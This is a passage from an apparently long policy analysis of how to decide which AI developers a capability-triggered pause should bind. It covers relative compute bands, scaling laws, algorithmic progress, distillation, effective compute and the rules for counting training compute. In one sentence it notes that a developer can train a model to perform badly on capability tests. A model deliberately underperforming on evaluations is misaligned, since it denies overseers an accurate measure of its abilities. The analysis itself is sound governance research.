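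Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% intervals. This is a weak test, because they had used data from the same years to set up the model. Their forecasts for the fixed cutoffs are also sensitive to assumptions. The median number of models above 10^25 at the end of 2028 ranges from 137 to 359 under the alternatives they tried. The highest figure comes from assuming that smaller models receive a larger share of the compute, which is one way to correct for the small models missing from the database.

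Developments since then look broadly consistent with the forecasts, though the evidence is thin. In April 2025, Epoch counted about 30 released models above 10^25, six of them from the previous two months, and Kumar and Manning report two above 10^26. At that rate, three a month, the total above 10^25 would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025 and would now be about 90. Both totals are above the forecast medians but within the intervals. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon pass the European cutoff, which also fits the forecasts. The forecast for the end of 2026 is zero to five models above 10^27, with a median of two. If Hot Air's figure of 10^27 for today's leading models is right, the true number may be near the top of that range.

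A more basic limitation for a triggered pause is that these counts are of models, while a pause binds developers. Fifteen models within one order of magnitude might come from fifteen companies or from five companies with three models each. The counts also include models from countries where an American or European pause would not apply, and they exclude models that companies use only internally.

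The forecasts give a rough idea of how much the choice of triggering model matters. A band with k = 10 would cover about 15 of the new models in 2026 if the largest model triggered the pause. If the triggering model used half an order of magnitude less training compute than the largest, the same band would cover about 22, because it would extend to one and a half orders of magnitude below the largest.

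### A moving reference in American export law

The United States briefly had a rule with a moving compute reference. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Commerce Department export rule usually called the AI Diffusion rule, required a licence to send a model's weights abroad if the model was trained with 10^26 operations or more and its developer had not published the weights. Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model.

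The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when they could download a better one. Officials or exporters had to identify the most advanced open-weight model, using a combination of common benchmarks, and then work out how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to train an equally capable model. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that needed no licence. In effect, the cutoff was 10^26 operations or this reference figure, whichever was higher.

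At first the exemption made no difference, because the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would have begun to matter as open models improved, and the cutoff would then have risen without an amendment. The rule also provided that the reference figure "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that exporters could rely on it.

A band measured from a triggering model would lack two of these advantages. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but only the triggering model's developer and whoever it tells know C*. The export reference could only rise, so exempt models stayed exempt, whereas the line in a pause could fall sharply if a small model triggered the pause.

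The export rule also shows how easily such drafting goes wrong. It let companies train an open-weight model further without a licence, up to a fixed number of operations or a quarter of a reference amount, whichever was higher. The bureau's explanation gives the fixed number as 2 × 10^25, but the rule itself has 2.5 × 10^25. If a law ordering companies to stop work contained the same discrepancy, a company whose training fell between the two figures would have good grounds to sue.

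The AI Diffusion rule took effect in January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, and on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the rule nevertheless remained legally in effect until the department completed a new rulemaking. In November 2026 the department replaced it with an interim rule on foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the interim rule took effect on 19 November and removed the control on model weights. The AI Diffusion rule is therefore a precedent for writing a moving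 reference into law, but it provides no evidence on whether companies and officials could have worked with one.

### An example with six developers

Suppose an industry has six developers, whose largest training runs used these amounts of compute:

| Developer | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 |
| B | 4 × 10^26 |
| C | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| D | 4 × 10^25 |
| E | 9 × 10^24 |
| F | 2 × 10^24 |

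Suppose also that each developer's largest model is the one that might trigger a pause. The next table shows which developers the pause would bind under the two fixed cutoffs, and under relative bands when A, B or D makes the finding. The developer that makes the finding always stops.

| Scope test | Line (operations) | Developers the pause binds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 10^25 | 10^25 | A, B, C, D |
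| Fixed cutoff of 10^26 | 10^26 | A, B, C (and D, if D triggers) |
| k = 3, A triggers | 1 × 10^26 | A, B, C |
| k = 3, B triggers | 1.33 × 10^26 | A, B |
| k = 3, D triggers | 1.33 × 10^25 | A, B, C, D |
| k = 10, A triggers | 3 × 10^25 | A, B, C, D |
| k = 10, B triggers | 4 × 10^25 | A, B, C, D |
| k = 10, D triggers | 4 × 10^24 | A, B, C, D, E |

With k = 3, C must stop if A triggers the pause but not if B does. With k = 10, E must stop only if D triggers it. If B triggers the pause with k = 10, D is exactly at the threshold and must stop because the definition includes equality. If B had reported 1% more compute, or D 1% less, D could have continued. Compute figures are often estimates, so a company in D's position would almost certainly dispute them.

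### The scope depends on who triggers the pause

If A and B crossed the capability threshold in the same week, the order of their reports could decide whether C stopped work. C, which has 40% of A's compute and 30% of B's, would have reason to complain, because its own models are the same in either case. The largest developer's finding would also bind the fewest rivals, although its model may well be the most dangerous.

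It makes some sense for the band to depend on which model triggers the pause. If D finds a dangerous capability in a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, everyone learns that this much compute can be enough. E has nearly a quarter of D's compute and may not be far behind. If A makes the same finding, E has only 3% of the triggering model's compute, so there is less reason to worry about E. The wider band in D's case reflects the evidence that a developer can reach the capability with less compute.

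That reasoning does not justify letting C continue when B triggers the pause. B's finding shows that 4 × 10^26 operations are enough, but 1.2 × 10^26 may be enough too. D's finding also does not prove that E is close, since D may have data or methods that E lacks.

A drafter could make the order of reports matter less by recalculating the line after each new finding, using the smallest triggering model so far. If B reported first and A a week later, C would have to stop in the second week. Reports could then only widen the band, which seems right, because each finding at lower compute is evidence that the capability requires less compute. The pause would still not bind C if A never reported.

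Developers could also try to influence the line by choosing which model to report. Large companies train families of models, so B might find the dangerous capability both in its largest model and in a smaller one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. With k = 10, reporting the smaller model would put the line at 5 × 10^24 and bind E, while reporting the largest would leave E free. B would have a motive to report the smaller model if E were a troublesome competitor. The rule could remove this motive by setting C* to the compute of the triggering developer's largest model with the capability, whichever model it reported. But that would discard the evidence that a smaller run was enough to produce the capability, which was the best reason for measuring from the triggering model.

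### C* is a trade secret

When a regulator announces the line, it reveals the triggering model's training compute. The law fixes k in advance, so if k is 10 and the line is at 4 × 10^25, anyone can work out that the triggering model used 4 × 10^26 operations. Developers keep such figures secret. In 2025, Erben and colleagues observed that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. A competitor that knows a model's training compute and can test the model can estimate how efficient its rival's methods are and roughly what the training cost.

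The company that reported the danger would have to make the disclosure, which would weaken the incentive for honest reporting that a triggered pause is meant to create.

The regulator could keep C* confidential. Every developer would file its own compute figures, and after a finding the regulator would tell each one only whether it had to stop. Some information would still leak. With k = 10, if D were ordered to stop, it would learn that C* was at most ten times its own compute, or 4 × 10^26, and if E received no order, it would learn that C* was more than 9 × 10^25. Anyone who knew both companies' figures and which of them had stopped could therefore place C* within a factor of about four and a half. That reveals much less than the exact number, but the range would narrow if more developers had runs near the cutoff.

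Secrecy makes the regulator's decisions harder to challenge. A company that has to halt its work will want to see the calculation, which divides a competitor's secret training compute figure by k. A court could examine the figure in private, or an independent expert could verify the result. Either would take time, and the company would presumably have to stay paused while it waited.

Rounding would reveal less about C* while keeping the line public. Suppose the regulator always rounded C* ÷ k down to the nearest 1 or 3 times a power of ten. With k = 10, a finding by B would give a line of 3 × 10^25 instead of 4 × 10^25, and competitors could infer only that C* was between 3 × 10^26 and 10^27. D would also no longer sit exactly on the line. With k = 3, the line would be at 10^26 whether A or B triggered the pause, so C would have to stop in both cases. However, a small difference in C* could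 still move the line a lot. If A's model had used 2.9 × 10^26 operations, the line would drop from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 and the pause would bind D as well.

### Measuring from the largest run, or by rank

A band measured from the largest run would bind the same rivals whoever made the finding. In the example, B's model would always be the reference. With k = 3, the line would be at 1.33 × 10^26 and the band would cover A and B, while k = 10 would lower the line to 4 × 10^25 and extend the band to C and D. A regulator could publish the line every three months, as in Kumar and Manning's illustration, to give developers some warning of whether a pause would bind them.

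Publishing it would not solve the secrecy problem, because B's compute would then always be public instead of only after a finding. The regulator could avoid this by using an outside estimate of the largest run, such as Epoch AI's, but it would then be basing a binding order on a figure that might be wrong.

A band measured from the largest run can also exempt a developer with more compute than the one that triggered the pause. If D triggered a pause with k = 3, the line would stay at 1.33 × 10^26 and C could continue, although it has three times as much compute as D. A drafter could fix this by also binding anyone with at least as much compute as the triggering model. A larger training run by one company can also release its rivals. If B trained a new model with 2 × 10^27 operations, a line with k = 10 would rise to 2 × 10^26, and C and D would drop out of the band, though they would be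 just as able as before to reproduce whatever A had found. A band measured from A's model would still include them.

Kumar and Manning leave open whether thresholds should be fixed or frontier-connected. They think the choice depends on whether a model's risk comes partly from the absolute amount of compute or from its position relative to the frontier. In a triggered pause, the finding links a specific danger to a specific amount of compute, which partly settles the question. This favours measuring from the triggering model, despite the greater uncertainty about whom the pause will bind.

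Ranking avoids the need for a band width. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a study of what developers have spent on training, counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The study also considered selecting models by quantile or by their distance from the historical trend. Those methods depend on how much data the researchers had on models outside the frontier, whereas a top-ten list requires good data only on the leaders. A regulator that ranked developers could likewise concentrate on getting accurate figures from a few companies. It could also publish the names of the top developers while revealing only the order of their compute.

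A ranking ignores how far apart developers are in compute. A rule binding the four largest developers would stop A, B, C and D, whoever triggered the pause. A rule binding five would add E, which has less than a fortieth of B's compute. If a sixth company then trained a model slightly larger than E's, E would be free to carry on, even though its own model was as capable as before.

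## Whether similar compute means similar capability

Every band described so far relies on the premise that developers using similar amounts of training compute end up with models of similar capability. The premise only has to hold well enough that developers rarely roughly match the triggering model's capability with less than 1/k of its compute. It can also fail when a developer uses a lot of compute to train a mediocre model.

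### The evidence from scaling laws

The premise comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used one:

L = E + A ÷ P^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, and P and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that no model can get below. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training data grows. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from past runs. Because training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, two developers who use the same methods, similar data and the same compute should reach about the same loss, provided both divide the compute sensibly between parameters and data. A developer with better methods has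 different constants, so the prediction is wrong for that developer.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a chain of correlations in which compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability, and capability tracks risk. None of these correlations is perfect. A capability can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and on a few tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only to pick out models for closer study. A scope test doesn't need the correlation between capability and risk, because the threshold finding has already shown that the capability is dangerous.

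It is hard to dispute that large increases in training compute go with more capable models. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 used about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 operations. Each step was an increase of about 70 times, and each model was visibly better than the one before. A band with k = 10 covers a little more than half of one such step on a logarithmic scale. With k = 100, a pause triggered by GPT-4 would have extended to models trained with as little compute as GPT-3. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms to progress in language models between 2012 and 2023.

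The evidence is thinner at the scale of a band, where developers' compute differs by a factor of three or ten. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes frontier models as arriving in waves, and places GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 in one wave with roughly equal capabilities and similar compute. Later measurements can be used to check how equal they were.

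### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and performance is uncertain and changes fast. She points to small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Hooker attributes these gains to cleaner data, training on instructions, distillation and other methods that add little or no training compute.

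These examples compare parameters, and the differences in compute are smaller. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists estimates of 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon 180B and 6.3 × 10^24 for Llama 3 70B. By the usual formula, the second figure implies about 15 trillion training tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on as many tokens would use about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. So Llama 3 8B had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but about a fifth of its compute. If Meta had trained only the 8B model, a band with k = 10 measured from Falcon would have covered the company, but a band with k = 3 would not.

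Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which amount of compute, so legislators cannot know where to put a threshold. This matters less for a band measured from the triggering model, because the finding identifies the model whose compute is the reference. Hooker recommends replacing fixed cutoffs with a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, alongside an index of several measures. But her objection to compute as a measure still applies to a band, because the regulator has to infer a rival's capability from its compute.

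Similar compute is least reliable as a sign of similar capability when the dangerous capability is narrow, as with the small protein-design models that a general cutoff misses. Gupta and colleagues compare two models on a standard test of image segmentation, which involves marking which parts of a picture show which object. A specialised model with 170 million parameters outscored a general one with 3 billion, by 81.7 to 73.4. The link between compute and capability is more plausible for abilities such as hacking, which combine programming, planning and general knowledge.

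### Capability scores from 2025

A fair test of the premise needs a measure of capability that does not itself depend on compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide one. They took 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and assumed that each model has a single capability level and each benchmark a single difficulty. The expected score depends on the difference between the two:

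score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and a is the steepness of that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the results together puts models on one scale, even those with no benchmark in common. The method uses no information about training compute or release dates.

On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At the end of 2025, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is four to five months of progress at that rate. They included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies were all spending heavily on compute, so the small gap between their models fits the premise that similar compute means similar capability.

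The 2024 wave looks less even. GPT-4 scores 1.60, and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1.81 and 1.97. A knowledgeable observer grouped these models together, partly because of their similar compute, but the gap between GPT-4 and the later Sonnet equals about eight months of progress at the frontier. Most of that gap probably reflects the time between their releases, since GPT-4 came out more than a year before the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

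A single score also doesn't show which tasks a model is best at. Anthropic's models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on one that required interpreting images, where Google's models did better. A particular capability triggers the pause. If that capability is hacking, a company that concentrates on programming may be ahead of a rival with the same compute and overall score.

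Reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems at length, provides the clearest recent example of models with similar training compute but different capabilities. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built on the same base. OpenAI has published no figure, but the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so a regulator comparing the two models' training compute would have seen little difference. With that training and more time to think, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On a set of hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95%, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch estimates that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely improved the scores. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the two models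 are 0.51 units apart, which is nearly a year of frontier progress.

### How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Because methods improve, a developer that trains later needs less compute for the same result. The factor by which this requirement falls each year, called g below, largely determines how wide a band must be. Estimates of g differ by more than a factor of ten.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured it for pretraining. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three collections of text that researchers have used for years, and had enough information to use 231 of them. They then added a term to the scaling law that lets each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass. Their preferred version, one of about 90 that they tried, gives the time in which better methods halve the parameters needed (T_P) and the time in which they halve the data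 needed (T_D). The halving time for compute follows from both:

1 ÷ T_C = 1 ÷ T_P + 1 ÷ T_D

If the parameters and the data each took 16 months to halve, the compute would halve every 8 months. The estimated halving time for compute is close to this, at about 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under 3 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold yearly rate to estimate that a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

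This estimate ends in 2023 and leaves out gains from post-training, so it misses reasoning training. Ho, Denain and colleagues compare training compute with capability scores, which reflect both pre-training and post-training. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about 6-fold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. An alternative calculation in their appendix, which they call unreliable, gives a median of about 10-fold and a range of 2 to 400. The lower end of the main range would mean no improvement in efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, so the range is wide mostly because there is little data on frontier models' compute.

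In December 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, estimated catch-up progress at 16- to 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that another developer already has. A follower can have help that the leader lacked, including published methods and the outputs of the leader's own model. Since a pause is meant to stop rivals from reproducing a capability that one developer has just found, catch-up progress is more relevant to its drafter than progress at the frontier.

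Progress may come mostly in jumps, but all these figures treat it as smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to developers' switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer that language models use now. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data. If progress keeps coming in jumps, a regulator that assumes g = 3 will usually make the band somewhat too wide and occasionally, just after a breakthrough, much too narrow. The gains also depended on scale. For a training run of about 10^15 operations, which is tiny by today's standards, all the innovations that the study tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 8. Smaller developers may therefore gain less from new methods than an average rate suggests.

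The rate of algorithmic progress could also rise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that research on algorithms is intellectual work that AI may automate fairly early. In that case, an estimate based on data from 2012 to 2023 would be a poor guide to the rate during a pause in 2028.

### The band width this implies

Suppose a rival trains a model t years after the triggering model, and the two are equally capable. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g a year, the rival needs only C* ÷ g^t. The band covers the rival if this is at least C* ÷ k, which gives a minimum width:

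k ≥ g^t

The table shows the minimum for the different estimates of g.

| Time between the two models | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 16 | 60 |
| 2 years | 9 | 36 | 256 | 3,600 |

If the models are six months apart, even the highest estimate fits inside a band with k = 10. At a year, whether it fits depends on the estimate, and at two years no usable band would be safe on the higher estimates. The gap starts when the triggering model is trained, so if a developer discovers a capability in an old model, its rivals have had longer to improve their methods. If the pause lasts six months and researchers outside it keep improving their methods, the compute they need will fall for another six months.

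A drafter of the law could replace part of k with g^t, so that the band widens as the triggering model ages. That would handle old models better than a fixed width, but someone would have to choose an official value for g.

The formula assumes that all developers are equally efficient on the same date, which they are not. Let e be the factor by which a rival is more efficient than the triggering developer was, apart from the passage of time. The requirement becomes:

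k ≥ e × g^t

The following comparisons suggest how large e can be. In 2022, researchers found a better way to divide compute between model size and data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that, at frontier scale, developers who had not yet adopted it needed 2 to 4 times as much compute as those who had. Meta's small Llama 3 model, released seven months after Falcon, performed better with about a fifth of the compute. General progress over those seven months accounts for a factor of 1.9 if g is 3 and 2.8 if g is 6. That leaves a factor of at least two to three for Meta's better data and methods, and more if we account for its model's better performance.

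Reasoning training was equivalent to a much larger increase in compute. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year while training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. If efficiency also improved 3- to 6-fold a year, a 0.55-unit gain is equivalent to using 13 to 27 times more compute with unchanged methods. By this rough conversion, the 0.51-unit gain from GPT-4o to o1 is equivalent to 11 to 21 times more compute. This agrees fairly well with the 5- to 20-fold range that Heim and Koessler cite for post-training improvements in general. Until competitors learned to train reasoning models too, OpenAI could have matched the capability of a rival with more than ten times its compute.

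The scope test should cover models about as capable as the triggering model, so the drafter also has to allow for rivals that are slightly behind. The 0.2-unit gap between the top ten models in 2025 corresponds, on the same conversion, to a factor of about 3. With this allowance, models six months apart and an e of 3, k is about 13 if g is 3 and about 24 if g is 6. A breakthrough like reasoning training would push k well above 50. The catch-up estimates of 16 to 60 should not be used in this calculation in the same way, because they probably already include some of the differences between developers.

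These numbers are rough, but they count against k = 3 and make k = 10 look like a minimum and k = 30 a better choice. The wider band seems only modestly more burdensome, since in Kumar and Manning's median forecast it would cover about 22 new models in 2026 instead of 15. A width of 100 or more would protect against a breakthrough, but it would also bind companies that are years behind.

### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5

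DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a useful historical test because its developer published what the calculation requires. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's model used about a sixth of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP estimated for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. If the two models were equally capable, g would be about 2.8. But DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o, which is 0.17 units above GPT-4 on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, so g was probably higher.

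A fixed cutoff of 10^25 would have missed DeepSeek-V3, which used about a third of that compute. A relative band would have covered it only if the band were wide enough. If GPT-4 had been the triggering model, k = 10 would have put the line at 2 × 10^24, low enough to cover DeepSeek-V3. If the trigger had been Google's Gemini 1.5, for which Gupta and colleagues list an estimate of 5 × 10^25, the same k would have put the line at 5 × 10^24, too high to cover it. Covering it would then have taken a k of at least 15, which is within the range just derived.

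A few weeks later, DeepSeek showed how quickly such a model can improve. It produced R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a model that had only been pretrained. This training raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% and, according to Epoch AI, used about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining. A regulator tracking DeepSeek's training compute would have recorded an increase of about 20%, too little to move the company over most thresholds.

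The premise also fails in the other direction, because a model trained with less compute can be more capable. Transformer reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had less pretraining than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI concluded that it probably used less training compute in total. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. That difference equals a year's progress, though the models were released about six months apart. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, also scores higher than GPT-4.5.

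If GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had come from different companies and GPT-5 had triggered a pause, the band would have covered the maker of GPT-4.5 for any value of k, because that company had used more compute, even though its model would have been a year behind. This looks like a mistake if the scope test is meant to find only developers that already have the capability, but more reasonable if it should also find those that could have it soon. A company with a very large pretrained model could add reasoning training for comparatively little compute once it knew how, so training compute partly measures how quickly a developer could catch up.

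Transformer attributes OpenAI's choice to temporary constraints. The company could not scale up pretraining while also running the experiments and services it needed, lacked enough computing power in one place, and was under pressure to release something better soon. Those constraints were already easing as companies signed contracts for new data centres. Larger pretraining runs would make capability track compute more closely again, though they would not make reasoning training less effective.

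### Distillation and extra computation at the time of use

In distillation, a developer trains a small student model to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher. The student learns from the teacher's answers, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which carry more information than ordinary text. The student therefore needs less training. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's compute. At that ratio, a band measured from the teacher would need a k of at least 33 to cover the student.

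Distillation within one company does little harm to the scope test, because the teacher is among the company's own models and its compute can bring the company into the band. Distillation from another company's model is the problem. A company that collects answers from a competitor's public service can produce a model far better than expected from its own compute, and the best teacher available may be the triggering model. The counting rules must settle whether the student's official figure includes any of the teacher's compute.

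Two models trained with similar compute can also differ in capability because one uses more computation when it runs. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and select the best answer, without changing its training compute. Tools have a similar effect. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model a much more capable programmer without further training by giving it access to files, programs and databases.

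In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons for much longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a difference of that size would require a k of 100. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, but he still considers compute thresholds useful for selecting models to examine.

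Developers can replace only some training compute with computation when the model is used, and they pay for that computation with every use, whereas they pay for training once. Heim and Koessler expect improvements made after pretraining to raise the capabilities of all models without letting a small one skip several generations, partly because some of these methods work better on larger models. Reasoning training has since produced bigger gains for less compute than this would suggest, but the gains also went to the companies with the largest base models. Epoch AI still expects frontier capabilities to appear among the developers that spend the most on compute.

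The cost of running a model many times may be a weak safeguard in a pause. A state agency or criminal group trying to break into one network can afford a hundred attempts, even though a company serving millions of people cannot afford that many for every question. A regulator should therefore know how much computation the evaluators allowed when they found the dangerous capability. If the model that triggered the pause succeeded only after thousands of attempts, a rival with the same training compute but few chips would be less able to use the capability. A rival with a weaker model and many chips might also succeed, by making more attempts, if the triggering model needed only one.

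### Effective compute

Effective compute is the proposed repair. It adjusts training compute for better methods, so that two models with equal values should have equal capability. In its simplest form, the regulator multiplies each developer's compute by the general improvement in efficiency since some reference date:

effective compute = C × g^t

Suppose a rival trained its model six months after the triggering model, with half as much compute. Its effective compute would be 0.87 times that of the triggering model if g = 3, and 1.22 times if g = 6. Across the full range of 1 to 50 that Ho, Denain and colleagues give for g, it would vary from 0.5 to 3.5 times. The adjustment can therefore place the same company well below the triggering model or well above it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that relies on effective compute, describes the concept as a simplification that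 neglects many features of algorithmic progress.

A single official rate corrects only for the passage of time. Two developers that trained on the same day receive the same credit even if one has excellent methods and the other poor ones, so the rate does not correct for e. For drawing a line, using the rate is equivalent to widening the band by g^t.

To correct for differences between developers, someone has to measure each model. In outline, researchers would train a series of models of different sizes with a fixed reference method, test them all, and plot their scores against compute. They would then give the new model the same test and use the plot to find how much compute the reference method would have needed to reach its score. The withdrawn American export rule called for a similar calculation for the best open-weight model.

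Anthropic has used effective compute for a task it suits better, deciding when to retest the company's own models. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, required new tests of a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic had full access to the models it was comparing and to its records of how much compute each method saved. An error would have meant testing a little too early or too late. A regulator deciding who must stop would have to compare models from different companies, each of which would benefit from a low estimate of its own effective compute.

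Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, mainly because nobody has agreed on which performance to measure or when. Loss is easy to calculate and improves smoothly with compute, but it may miss what a model can do after post-training. Results on capability tests depend on how the testers prompt the model, and a developer can train the model to do badly on them. No one can measure effective compute before training. Outsiders would also need details that companies keep secret to calculate it, and publishing both the ordinary and the effective figure would reveal how efficient a company's methods are.

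*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide pause mechanism based on compute rather than capability tests, because tests cannot detect dangers that nobody thought to look for. It acknowledges that any compute threshold will become less effective as algorithms improve. Using effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic progress, would reduce this problem, but the adjustment would depend on the capability tests that compute was meant to replace.

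## What counts as training compute for one model

The comparisons so far have treated each model's training compute as a single number. This was nearly accurate for GPT-4, because one pretraining run used almost all of the compute. Developers today may also run long reinforcement learning, generate synthetic data (training text written by another model), and train on a stronger model's outputs. A pause may bind a developer only if the scope test counts the compute used for these steps.

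### Three counting rules

The narrowest rule counts only pretraining. Heim and Koessler recommended it in 2024 for three reasons. First, scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, and no similar evidence supports a total that includes later stages. Second, fine-tuning used little compute, usually about 1% of the amount used for pretraining. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest share they knew of was about 14%. Third, developers fine-tune the same pretrained model many times, often at other companies, so a rule that included fine-tuning would require a new measurement after each round.

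California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" by the developer, according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. The definition does not mention synthetic data. A lawyer could argue that the compute used to generate such data counts toward the original run, but the wording does not require that reading.

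The EU counts the widest range of activities. A recital in the AI Act's preamble includes those "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

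Executive Order 14110 did not say whether fine-tuning counted as training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could have avoided reporting a model by training it with just under 10^26 operations and then improving it with heavy fine-tuning. A rival that used the same total compute to train a new model would have had to report it. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% when it reached 14.4%. Epoch AI, by contrast, describes the order as adding pretraining and post-training compute together.

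Heim and Koessler's second reason was sound for the models of 2024 but is weaker now. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B on examples took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of its pretraining compute. But they say that a year earlier they would probably not have expected post-training to take as large a share as it did for DeepSeek's R1. Heim is one of the study's four authors, though they do not all endorse every claim in it. The study recommends counting all computation that directly updates the released model's parameters, and excluding other computation only if it meets stated criteria.

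The third reason is weaker in a triggered pause than in a general reporting law. A regulator would mostly need figures from a few large developers about their own models, and those developers know how much fine-tuning they have done. A pretraining-only rule also requires someone to define where pretraining ends. Otherwise, a developer could lower its official figure without changing the model by stopping its main run early and calling the rest "continued training".

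### What the EU counts and leaves out

An annex to the Commission's guidelines applies the general rule to particular activities. The table lists the main ones, with the Commission's reasons where it gives any.

| Activity | Counted? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that directly contributes to parameter updates | Yes | It contributes to the model's capabilities |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes | The developer had to generate all the samples to select the good ones |
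| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None given |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No | None given |

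The list also deals with failed experiments and weights taken from earlier models, which matter mainly when a regulator adds up a developer's compute across many runs.

#### Synthetic data

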